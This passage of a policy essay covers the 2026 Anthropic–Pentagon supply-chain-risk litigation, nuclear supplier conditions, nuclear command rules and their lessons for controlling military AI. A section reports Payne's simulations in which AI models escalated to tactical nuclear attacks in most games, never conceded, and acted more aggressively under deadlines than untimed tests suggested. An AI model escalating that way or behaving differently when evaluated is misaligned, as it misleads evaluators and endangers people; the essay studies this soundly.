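Two episodes made the department more suspicious. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for it, said that Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions to their limits at a December meeting if the department telephoned in real time to ask. He described this as "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought power beyond its usage policy, but a commander would understandably not want to make that call. Then an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over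 Claude Supply Label* (2026) says media reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a finding that lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

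On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the department and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth ordered the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even on work unrelated to defence. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed him to impose this wider ban.

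Hegseth signed the formal findings on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo by Michael, and the department gave its units up to 180 days to remove Claude. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." The government also later discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found this conduct hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

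### The Defense Production Act threat

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government require companies to accept defence orders and fill them before other orders. Hegseth never used it against Anthropic, so no court has ruled on whether he could have. The regulations let a company reject such an order if the buyer will not meet the company's usual terms of sale, or if the company does not supply the product, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was a usual term, and that it had never sold Claude to anyone without a usage policy.

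The government's reply would have been stronger than it first appears, because the two limits were only contractual. The department already had the model it wanted and needed only Anthropic's permission, without anything being built or retrained. A company that had trained its limits into the model would probably have a better defence, because it could say that the government was demanding a new product.

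Judge Lin pointed out that the two threats contradict each other. The government would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security under the Defense Production Act, but it treated the company as a danger by designating it.

### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth had based the designations on two laws, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a party challenging an exclusion under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 must go to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic challenged the other designation and the wider bans in the California district court.

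The courts disagreed from the start. On 26 March Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures in her case. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. MeriTalk quotes its reasoning that "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" weighed less than the danger of judges managing how the department obtained AI during a war. The final rulings came in August and September:

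| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest act covered | To "otherwise subvert" a system | To "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes |
| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
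| Could the department act before hearing Anthropic? | No | Yes |
| Result | Designation and wider bans set aside | Exclusion upheld, 2–1 |

Judge Lin read "adversary" and "subvert" as referring to covert attacks, which do not include openly insisting on contract terms. By then the department had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. Its only remaining technical argument was that AI models are opaque, so a supplier might hide something in a new one, but this was true of every AI supplier. Only "trust" set Anthropic apart from the others, and in his memo Michael attributed the loss of trust to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Judge Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. She also found no sign that the department had seriously considered milder measures. Anthropic lost its claim that the president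 had exceeded his powers.

At the D.C. Circuit, Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to grant it. A supplier could therefore meet the definition without bad intent, because the test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Anthropic's training shapes every new version of Claude, and the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", so the majority did not need to find a "kill switch" in the model. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Katsas had made the same point at the hearing in May, when he said it hardly mattered whether the judges looked at the current model or the one the department would need three months later. The majority also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions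 had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

The two courts gave different accounts of Anthropic's speech. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the D.C. Circuit majority's argument that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and that the department had kept doing business with it until the negotiations failed. This is a good explanation of why the department stopped buying Claude, but not of why Hegseth told every military contractor to end all dealings with Anthropic. Judge Lin had to rule on that order, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion from the department's supply chain. The timing does not show whether the department was reacting to Amodei's refusal or to his public criticism, because both were in the same statement.

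Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that the words around "manipulate" in the statute, including "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", showed that Congress was concerned with "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, quotes her objection that, under the majority's reading, a contractor willing and able to enforce limits the department finds unreasonable would pose "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. She concluded that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

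Henderson also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. She did not decide the free speech claim, because she thought the statute gave Hegseth no authority to act. She argued that Anthropic did not fall within the definition, but the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports the opposite in its summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

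Henderson's reading seems better. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, such as help with making biological weapons. Under the majority's definitions, each of them "manipulates" its product to "deny" a function. The secretary must still find that an exclusion is necessary for national security and that no milder measure is reasonably available, but the majority gave him considerable deference on both. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress's account of the threat supported a different reading.

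The rulings are compatible because they apply different laws. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower law. Currently, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work its contractors do for it, but other agencies may buy Claude. Techdirt reports that Judge Lin also made her order against the government permanent.

Neither court decided whether Claude is reliable enough to control weapons, or whether using AI to watch Americans on a large scale would be legal. They also didn't say who should settle a dispute about whether a particular use is lawful. Neither ruling requires the department to buy Claude or Anthropic to sell it.

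Neither case was over in late November. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026) expected it to agree because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). In the other case, the government had appealed against Judge Lin's temporary order in April, but both sides asked the appeals court to wait for the D.C. Circuit.

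### Two principles in conflict

Most supporters of the department start from the principle that elected governments should make military decisions. Voters can remove a president and Congress can refuse to pay for a war, but the public cannot dismiss a company's chief executive. Commanders also know things about an operation that they cannot tell a supplier. If every supplier could forbid some lawful uses, soldiers would have to follow dozens of companies' rules as well as the law, and a dispute over the wording of a rule might arise during a battle.

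Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, grants that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Thayer, who wrote a brief supporting the department, objects to a vendor selling the military a system it depends on and then reserving control over lawful uses. Amodei accepted much of this, and stated in his refusal that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

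Anthropic's supporters argue that a supplier may decline to sell for uses it thinks unsafe or wrong. The maker of a product often knows better than the buyer where it fails, and shares some of the blame for selling it for a job it cannot do safely. Restricting the government to "lawful" uses can also be a weak limit. The government's own lawyers decide what is lawful, sometimes in secret, and legislators may not yet have considered what the technology makes possible. For instance, an agency may legally buy location records from a data broker, and a model could combine millions of them into a detailed account of people's lives. A free society also relies on people being able to refuse to take part, and a company cannot freely refuse if the state can ruin it for doing so.

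These principles do not conflict before a sale, when either side can refuse the deal. During an operation the government has a much stronger claim, because a supplier that switched off a model could get soldiers killed. Conditions that continue after delivery are harder to settle. Anthropic had stated its two conditions openly and could not enforce them during an operation, so Hegseth's charge that it wanted a "veto power" over the military poorly described the models in use.

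The department had a better argument about the future, which was that it did not want to rely on models trained by a company that disagreed with it about their purpose. But it could deal with that by changing suppliers, and neither court questioned its freedom to do so. Hegseth went well beyond that by trying to cut Anthropic off from every company that works with the military. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it, worried about the consequences of working with it.

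### The terms other companies accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the department on 27 February, hours after the ban on Anthropic, and published some of the contract's wording the next day. Under that wording, the department may use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes", but the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After criticism, the two sides added that, consistent with applicable laws, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals".

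The wording on weapons mostly repeats rules the department already had. OpenAI says that changing those rules later would not loosen the limit, because the contract refers to them as they stood when it was signed. The published extracts are too short to confirm this. The surveillance clause is firmer, although the word "intentionally" leaves room for information about Americans that an agency collects while looking for something else.

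OpenAI also said it would provide the model only through the cloud, keep control of its safety systems and involve staff with security clearances. If it has kept those powers, it could detect and block more than Anthropic could. Amodei, who runs a competing company, called the arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that they might think one military operation good and another bad, but "You don't get to weigh in on that." CNBC reported the remark from a partial transcript, and Techdirt reads it as leaving operational decisions entirely to Hegseth. A company can still run safety filters without choosing operations, but those filters could now bring it under the D.C. Circuit's broad definition of a supply chain risk.

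Google has not published its contract for classified work. According to press reports in April, the contract allows "any lawful government purpose". It reportedly states that the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it also gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions, and requires the company to adjust its safety filters at the government's request. As reported, these terms describe the system's intended use but give Google no way to hold the government to it.

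xAI had accepted an all-lawful-use standard for classified systems in February. In May the department announced agreements with several other companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, for lawful operational use on its classified networks.

Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of the disputed uses but did not stop the department from pursuing them with other models. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but like the atomic scientists of 1945, they did not control what their employers had built. Only Congress, or several leading suppliers insisting on the same terms, could set a limit that applied whichever model the department bought. Suppliers that coordinated their terms might face questions under competition law.

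### Canada's reactor and India's bomb

Nuclear suppliers have attached conditions to their sales since the 1950s. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, later named CIRUS, and the United States supplied the heavy water it needed to run. India promised to use the reactor and its products only for peaceful purposes. The IAEA did not yet exist, and the agreement included no inspections that would let Canada check whether India kept its promise.

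India made fuel for the reactor and built its own plant to extract plutonium from the used fuel. In 1971 Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, warned India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, that Canada would reassess its nuclear cooperation if India used Canadian-supplied facilities, or plutonium from them, to make an explosive device. Gandhi replied that there was no need to interpret the agreements in light of a hypothetical event. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from CIRUS. It denied breaking its promise, calling the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion".

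Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days and ended it in 1976. This delayed a power reactor in Rajasthan that Canadian engineers had been helping to build, and India had to finish it alone. But Canada could not recover the plutonium, and CIRUS kept running until 2010. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

The case shows two weaknesses that an "any lawful use" contract can share. India decided for itself what "peaceful" meant, much as a government's lawyers decide what "lawful" means. By the time Canada objected, India no longer needed Canadian help to run the reactor. India's test was public, so Canada knew about it, but an AI supplier would have no comparable sign that a government had broken a promise about surveillance.

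### American consent rights

The United States made its own conditions much stricter in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. Countries that want American reactors or fuel normally sign a 123 agreement, named after a section of the Atomic Energy Act. A partner without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA inspection of all its nuclear activities. It needs American consent to enrich or reprocess material supplied under the agreement, or to pass that material to another country. Reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel, as India did with fuel from CIRUS. If the partner tests a nuclear device, the United States can demand the return of the material and equipment it supplied.

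The value of such rights depends heavily on how much the buyer still needs the supplier. Canada also sold Taiwan a research reactor similar to CIRUS. In 1988, after a Taiwanese nuclear scientist working with the CIA exposed weapons research, Taiwan shut the reactor down under American pressure. Taiwan relied on American fuel for its power stations and American weapons for its defence, so the United States had far more to withhold from Taiwan than Canada had from India.

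A supplier can lose some of its power to set conditions when the buyer has another source. The United States had promised fuel for a power station at Tarapur in India, but a 1978 US law required India to open all its nuclear sites to inspectors before it could receive more. India refused. In 1982 the two governments agreed that France would supply the fuel instead. Tarapur stayed under inspection, but the United States did not get inspectors into the rest of India's nuclear programme.

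### What a condition is worth

A simple calculation shows how these factors combine. Let *B* be what a buyer would gain by breaking a condition, *p* the chance that the supplier finds out, and *L* what the buyer would lose if the supplier then left. A buyer that cared only about its own advantage would keep the condition when

*p* × *L* > *B*

Suppose the buyer would gain 1 by breaking the condition and lose 10 if it lost the supplier. The buyer will keep its word if the chance of discovery is above 10%. If a competing supplier enters the market and the potential loss falls to 2, that chance must be above 50%. If the loss falls below 1, even perfect inspection will not deter the buyer. With CIRUS, India could be sure that Canada would find out, but it had too little to lose to be deterred. Taiwan's potential loss was enormous.

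For Claude Gov, *p* was close to zero because Anthropic could not see how the department used the model. *L* was harder to judge. Hegseth wanted six more months of service from a company he had just called a security risk, which suggests the department could not replace Claude immediately. But other suppliers were ready to accept his terms.

Real governments consider more than their own advantage. Officials may keep a contractual promise because their lawyers tell them to, because they agree with it, or because a colleague might report a breach. For now, a condition that applies on a classified network depends almost entirely on such people inside the government.

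A supplier could try to raise both numbers by insisting on inspection and making itself hard to replace. But under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a department can treat its continuing need for a supplier's next model as the source of the risk, so having enough leverage to enforce a condition may give the government grounds to exclude the supplier.

An AI supplier would have to adapt consent rights before using them. Inspectors can measure and trace nuclear material, but the only trace of a model's answers is in the customer's records. An inspector with a security clearance, independent of both sides, could examine those records and tell the supplier only whether the customer had kept to the terms. The IAEA offers some precedent, since states admit its inspectors on the understanding that they will protect confidential information.

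In return, the supplier could promise never to interrupt a model in use and to take any dispute to an agreed judge or arbitrator. The licence would have a fixed end date, and the supplier could refuse to renew it if the buyer broke the conditions. This would address the department's most serious worry, that a model might stop working during an operation, and give the supplier a reason to believe its conditions mattered. The buyer would have to agree to delete the model when the licence expired and to let the inspector confirm the deletion.

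A government may refuse any such inspection. The supplier then has to assume that the government could use the model for anything the model can do. If any of those uses would be unacceptable to the supplier, its only dependable protection is to withhold the model.

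## Controlling use inside a government

Once a model runs on a government's own secure network, as Claude did at the Department of War, its supplier can do little to control how officials use it. Control then depends on the government's internal rules. The rules the United States has developed for nuclear weapons over eighty years are the most detailed precedent for military AI.

### Custody and the right to decide

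At first the civilian Atomic Energy Commission held the finished bombs, so the armed forces could not use one until the commission handed it over. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked President Truman to give the military custody. He argued that the forces needed to train with the weapons and that a handover in a crisis would cause delay. Truman refused. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, wrote in his diary that Truman said the bomb killed women and children and so was not a military weapon.

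That September the National Security Council adopted NSC-30, a policy that required the armed forces to be ready to use atomic weapons but left the decision to use them to the president. The policy set no conditions in advance for when he should do so.

The policy still stands in substance, but civilian custody did not last. In April 1951, during the Korean War, Truman transferred nine bomb cores to the air force. Eisenhower transferred far more, and by the end of the 1950s the military held most of the stockpile. President Johnson handed over the rest in 1967. Presidents kept the right to decide on the bombs' use, but a separate agency no longer controlled the military's access to them.

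A design change removed another barrier to unauthorized use. The core of an early bomb was a separate part, which the crew inserted before an attack. From the late 1950s, engineers sealed the core inside the weapon, which made it quicker to use but also meant that anyone who seized it had everything they needed to use it.

### Locks and second people

In December 1960, members of a congressional committee toured NATO bases in Europe and found American bombs mounted on allied aircraft, guarded by a lone American sentry. Their alarm helped persuade President Kennedy in June 1962 to order permissive action links for the nuclear weapons in NATO's forces. These locks meant that a crew could look after a weapon for years without being able to arm it. Some early versions were simple combination locks. Later ones were electronic, sat deep inside the weapon, and disabled it after too many wrong codes.

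The two-person rule protects nuclear weapons during work that a lock cannot control. Nobody may be alone with a weapon or its critical parts. Each of the two people must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong, so a disturbed or disloyal technician would need an accomplice.

The armed services resisted some of the locks. The navy kept them off its submarine missiles until the 1990s, because a submarine might lose contact with the shore when it needed the code. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, said that in the 1970s the air force set the unlock code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The air force denied this.

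### How a launch order works

If the United States detected an attack, a launch order would go through six steps:

1. Satellites detect the heat of the missiles' engines and radars track their flight. Officers judge whether the attack is real.
2. The president joins a secure call with commanders and whichever advisers they can reach.
3. The president chooses a response, usually from prepared options in a satchel that a military aide carries.
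4. An officer at the Pentagon's command centre reads out a challenge code, and the president answers from a card.
5. The command centre sends the crews a short coded message with the chosen plan, the time of launch and the codes to unlock the weapons.
6. The crews compare the message with codes in their safes, unlock the weapons and turn their keys together.

Land-based missiles can launch within minutes of the order. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) puts the traditional time for confirming an attack and choosing a response at roughly 15 to 30 minutes. It predicts that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons will cut this to under ten minutes.

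The code on the president's card confirms who is giving the order, but nobody has to agree that the order is wise. The defence secretary has no veto. An officer must refuse an illegal order, but military lawyers have already reviewed the prepared options, so a crew would have little reason to think one of them was illegal. The president also has sole authority to order a nuclear attack when nobody has attacked the United States, although the lack of time that justifies sole authority when responding to an attack may not exist then.

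Officials have sometimes improvised a check. In the last days of Richard Nixon's presidency, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to consult him before carrying out any unusual order from the White House. No law gave him that right, so the check depended on the commanders' cooperation.

### States and allies that share the decision

India's published doctrine gives the decision to use nuclear weapons to a political council chaired by the prime minister. Officials say Pakistan's National Command Authority, made up of civilian and military leaders, decides by consensus if it can. In Russia, the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff each have a briefcase linked to the command system, though outsiders disagree about whether an order needs more than one of the three. China is closer to the American arrangement. According to AI Frontiers, sole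 authority rests with the chairman of its Central Military Commission, who is also the Communist Party's general secretary.

A council protects against one leader's bad judgement only if its members can refuse. If they owe their positions to the leader, or if the army has most of the power on the council, their agreement may provide little protection.

Allies have used a more dependable method, dividing physical control of the weapons between them. From 1959 to 1963 Britain hosted 60 American Thor missiles under a dual-key arrangement. A British officer had the key to launch the missile and an American officer had the key to arm its warhead. Britain's refusal would have stopped a launch even if the Americans had ignored it, whereas the Quebec Agreement had given Britain only a written right to be asked. Control of the American bombs now in Europe is similarly divided. Allied pilots would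 drop some of them, but American troops guard them and the United States controls the codes.

### The two failures

A nuclear command system can fail if someone uses a weapon without authority or if the forces do not act on a valid order. Political scientists call this the always/never problem, because weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never otherwise. A safeguard against one failure tends to make the other more likely.

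Suppose an officer has a 99% chance of carrying out a valid order and a 1% chance of joining an unauthorised launch. If one officer can launch alone, those are the chances of each outcome. If two officers must act together and decide independently, the chance of an unauthorised launch falls to 0.01%, but the chance that a valid order is carried out falls to about 98%.

Adding more crews can reduce both risks. The Minuteman force groups its missiles into squadrons with five launch centres, each with a crew of two, and a launch normally needs commands from two centres. On the same assumptions, fewer than one in a million valid orders would fail, because two crews could still launch the missiles if the other three refused or died. The chance that two crews would join an unauthorised launch is about one in ten million. The assumption that crews fail independently is generous, because one attack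 could destroy several centres, and a convincing false order could fool every crew.

Some governments give up some control because they fear being unable to retaliate. Eisenhower secretly authorised certain commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from the president. Russia reportedly still maintains Perimeter, a Soviet system that passes launch authority to lower levels if a nuclear strike silences the leadership. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point describes Perimeter as semiautomated and cites North Korea's 2022 statement that it would launch "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system.

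### The rules for military AI

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The January 2023 version does not ban such weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. Some defensive systems, such as those that protect a ship from incoming missiles under an operator's supervision, are exempt from this review.

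The directive lets an officer exercise judgement by deciding where and when to switch a weapon on. It does not require a human to approve each attack, though many people read it that way. In a September 2025 statement, 42 states called for "meaningful human control", which sounds stricter. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional site, lists it alongside Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". None of these phrases specifies how long an operator should spend on a decision or what information the operator should have.

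In June 2026 Trump ordered a new version of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that, so a newer version may have replaced the 2023 text. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had no fixed revision cycle before. Annual revision makes sense when models change so quickly, but it also gives each defence secretary a regular opportunity to loosen the rules. A week after Trump's order, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a hurried update could endanger American and allied troops. He asked how Hegseth would reduce the risk if the update shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement.

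Trump's order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also settles an issue from the Anthropic dispute in the government's favour by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that the armed forces depend on. The memorandum requires systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor and correct them. But it does not specify who outside the chain of command, if anyone, should be able to stop a misuse.

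These documents differ a good deal in legal force:

| Rule | What it is | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Department order | The department's staff, until the secretary changes it |
| NSPM-11, June 2026 | Presidential order | Federal agencies, until a president revokes it |
| Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025 | Statement of policy in a law | Nobody directly, since it has no penalties or enforcement |
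| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Political declaration | Neither country legally |
| UN General Assembly resolutions | Recommendations | No state |
| Senate committee's text for fiscal 2027 | Bill, approved in committee in June 2026 | The department, if Congress enacts it |

Section 1638 says that AI should not weaken the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. The Senate committee's bill would go further and prohibit AI from making any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the bill would also put the directive's review process into law. Operators would have to be able to intervene in an autonomous weapon or shut it down, and the weapon would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon would collect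 reports of failures and near misses. The House committee's version contains less and defers more to the Pentagon. Neither the Senate text nor the existing rules would stop the military from using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid.

At a meeting in Peru in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers argues that this was easy to agree on because neither leader would have considered giving that decision to a machine. That is probably right about the United States and China. The promise would mean more from Russia or North Korea, which are not parties to it, because both have shown more interest in automatic retaliation.

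In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 to call for more talks on autonomous weapons. A year later it adopted a resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems, though the United States and Russia voted against it. States arranged to meet in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, according to *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* (Travers, 2026) and other reports published before the meeting.

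Autonomous weapons are spreading. *AI Is Killing Autonomously* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack near Bakhmut, Ukraine, about two years earlier, in which ten drones that identified their own targets killed at least two soldiers. The Pentagon plans an Autonomous Warfare Command that would start work by October 2027. According to a memo obtained by Vincent (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines*, 2026), the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation.

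### The King's College simulations

In *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three AI models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in simulated crises. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a contest over resources, fear of a first strike and a threat to a regime's survival.

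On each turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at once. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and were described in words, without numbers to rank their severity. To represent accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model.

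Payne treated nuclear threats, including alerts and demonstrations, as signalling rather than use. Use began with an attack by tactical nuclear weapons, the shorter-range kind meant for a battlefield. At least one side made such an attack in 20 of the 21 games (95%). The exception must have been GPT-5.2 against itself, since neither side in that game went beyond signalling.

The 95% is the share of games in which either side made at least one nuclear attack, though newspapers often reported it as how often the models chose nuclear weapons. Claude used tactical weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Full strategic war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times the accident rule turned a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into full war.

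Other results are more useful to someone who might rely on a model's advice. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. An evaluator who had tested it only in games without deadlines would have thought it much more cautious than it was. Payne admits that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

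The simulations cannot show how likely a real government is to use nuclear weapons. A real leader has allies, advisers and a population to lose, whereas the models could lose only a game with set conditions for victory. The instructions also pushed the models towards risk, because one leader's profile described him or her as tolerant of it and the player read in some scenarios that the opportunity might not come again. No people played the same games, so the results cannot show whether the models were more aggressive than humans would have been. The models are also several versions behind those in use today. Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial" and says nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions.

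The results also depend on how the researcher builds the game. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, by Leo Keay, reports hundreds of simulations of more realistic wars, including one between the United States and China over Taiwan. Nuclear use usually stayed limited and tended to begin when one side was about to lose the conventional fighting in a region. Keay had the model reason from doctrine and past cases, and follow a procedure that made it weigh escalation against restraint. This setup could have made the model's behaviour more realistic, or simply steered it towards the caution in the material.

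### What human approval is worth

AI is more likely to affect a nuclear decision by shaping the warning assessments and options that reach the president than by giving the order. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that commanders under pressure may get algorithm-written menus of responses that leave out more creative choices. People also tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement (automation bias). A rule that a human must give the order protects the third step of the launch sequence but not the first two.

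The same problem has come up in conventional war. During the 2026 war with Iran, the US military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" but said that humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News (2026). In February a Pentagon spokesman had said that the department did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". Both statements come from the military, and neither includes details of what the humans examined before they approved a strike.

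AI Frontiers reports that US forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, which is about 360 a day, or one every four minutes. That pace doesn't prove that humans approved the software's choices without careful review, because many people can review targets at once. Spending half an hour on each target would take 180 hours of work a day, which about two dozen officers could do in eight-hour shifts. Better evidence would be how often reviewers rejected a target, and whether they had information that had not come through the same software.

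Suppose a program proposes 100 targets and five are wrong. A reviewer with separate sources might catch four of the five, while one who sees only the program's summary might catch one. In both cases the military could truthfully say that a human approved every strike. Neither reviewer would notice a better option that the program had left out.

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) gives an example that predates these tools. In Afghanistan in 2009, Ramos was leading an American Ranger platoon twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position, so he authorised his men to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos concludes that machines should inform such decisions but never make them, because close combat demands judgement they lack. His story equally supports the more modest conclusion that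 an army needs a person who is responsible for the decision if it is to investigate mistakes and punish recklessness. Ramos was an experienced human and still got it wrong because his sources all agreed, but he knew at once that the decision had been his and told his commander so.

### A permissive action link for AI

A permissive action link can lock a warhead because the warhead has one dangerous function and the lock is part of the mechanism that performs it. An AI model has no single function to lock. Engineers can encrypt a model's weights and send the key only to approved chips, which would make a stolen copy useless without the key. This controls who can run the model, but an authorised user can still ask it for anything it will answer.

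A closer equivalent would be a lock in the weapon that the model directs. Designers could build a drone whose firing circuit works only after an officer sends a coded authorisation, valid for a certain area and time. The model could find and follow targets but could not fire on its own. Nuclear weapons already have such a lock, so a government could use AI elsewhere in its command system without giving the model the codes.

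Requiring permission to fire brings back the always/never problem. Jamming can cut a drone's radio link, so an army whose drones need permission may lose them to an enemy whose drones do not. That is one reason for building weapons like those at Bakhmut. A commander might accept the risk of such losses for a weapon that could start a nuclear war, but not for a drone attacking a trench.

Many harmful uses of AI, such as mass surveillance, have no equivalent of a warhead's firing circuit that could be locked. According to the Modern War Institute, nuclear security is ultimately about controlling people, whereas AI safety also means controlling a system that might outwit its makers. A model that writes an officer's briefing can influence the officer's decision, which a warhead cannot do.

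The two-person rule would be hard to apply to AI because there would be so many requests to review. The United States has about 3,700 warheads, which mostly sit under guard. If 5,000 staff in one government office each sent a model 50 requests a day, a second person would have to review 250,000 requests. At one minute each, that would take more than 4,000 hours a day, or over 500 full-time reviewers. The reviewers would also soon stop paying attention, since almost every request would be harmless.

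A government can therefore adapt the nuclear rules only for a short list of actions. It could require two people with separate sources of information to approve a strike on a new kind of target or a search across Americans' personal records, and keep logs of everything else for later inspection. The second person should not work for the first. Under NSPM-11, a supplier cannot hold a key that stops a system in use, like the one Britain held for Thor missiles, but an inspector general or a separate command could. The Senate committee's proposals for shutdown controls and records would make these checks easier to build, though they do not require a second approver.

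Governments also have reason to want their rivals to control weapons well, because another country's accident could start a war. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding studies when the United States helped other nuclear powers with safety and security technology. Simple ideas are easy to pass on, and in the 1960s American officials talked openly about permissive action links partly so that the Soviet Union would copy them. But engineers cannot learn to build a complex lock from a description. They need long contact with people who have built one, and those people may reveal how their own weapons work. Ding argues that this kind of help requires trust, which the two sides develop by working together.

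Washington declined to share the locks with China in the 1990s. Pakistan, which accepted some American help with nuclear security after 2001, worried that American devices might contain a hidden means of disabling its weapons. Chinese and American generals would have the same worry about each other's software for controlling military AI. The two governments could more easily exchange broad practices, such as keeping models away from launch codes or testing them under deadlines, because each could build its own version. They probably could not share anything more detailed until their engineers had worked together on something less sensitive.

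## Limiting who can obtain the technology

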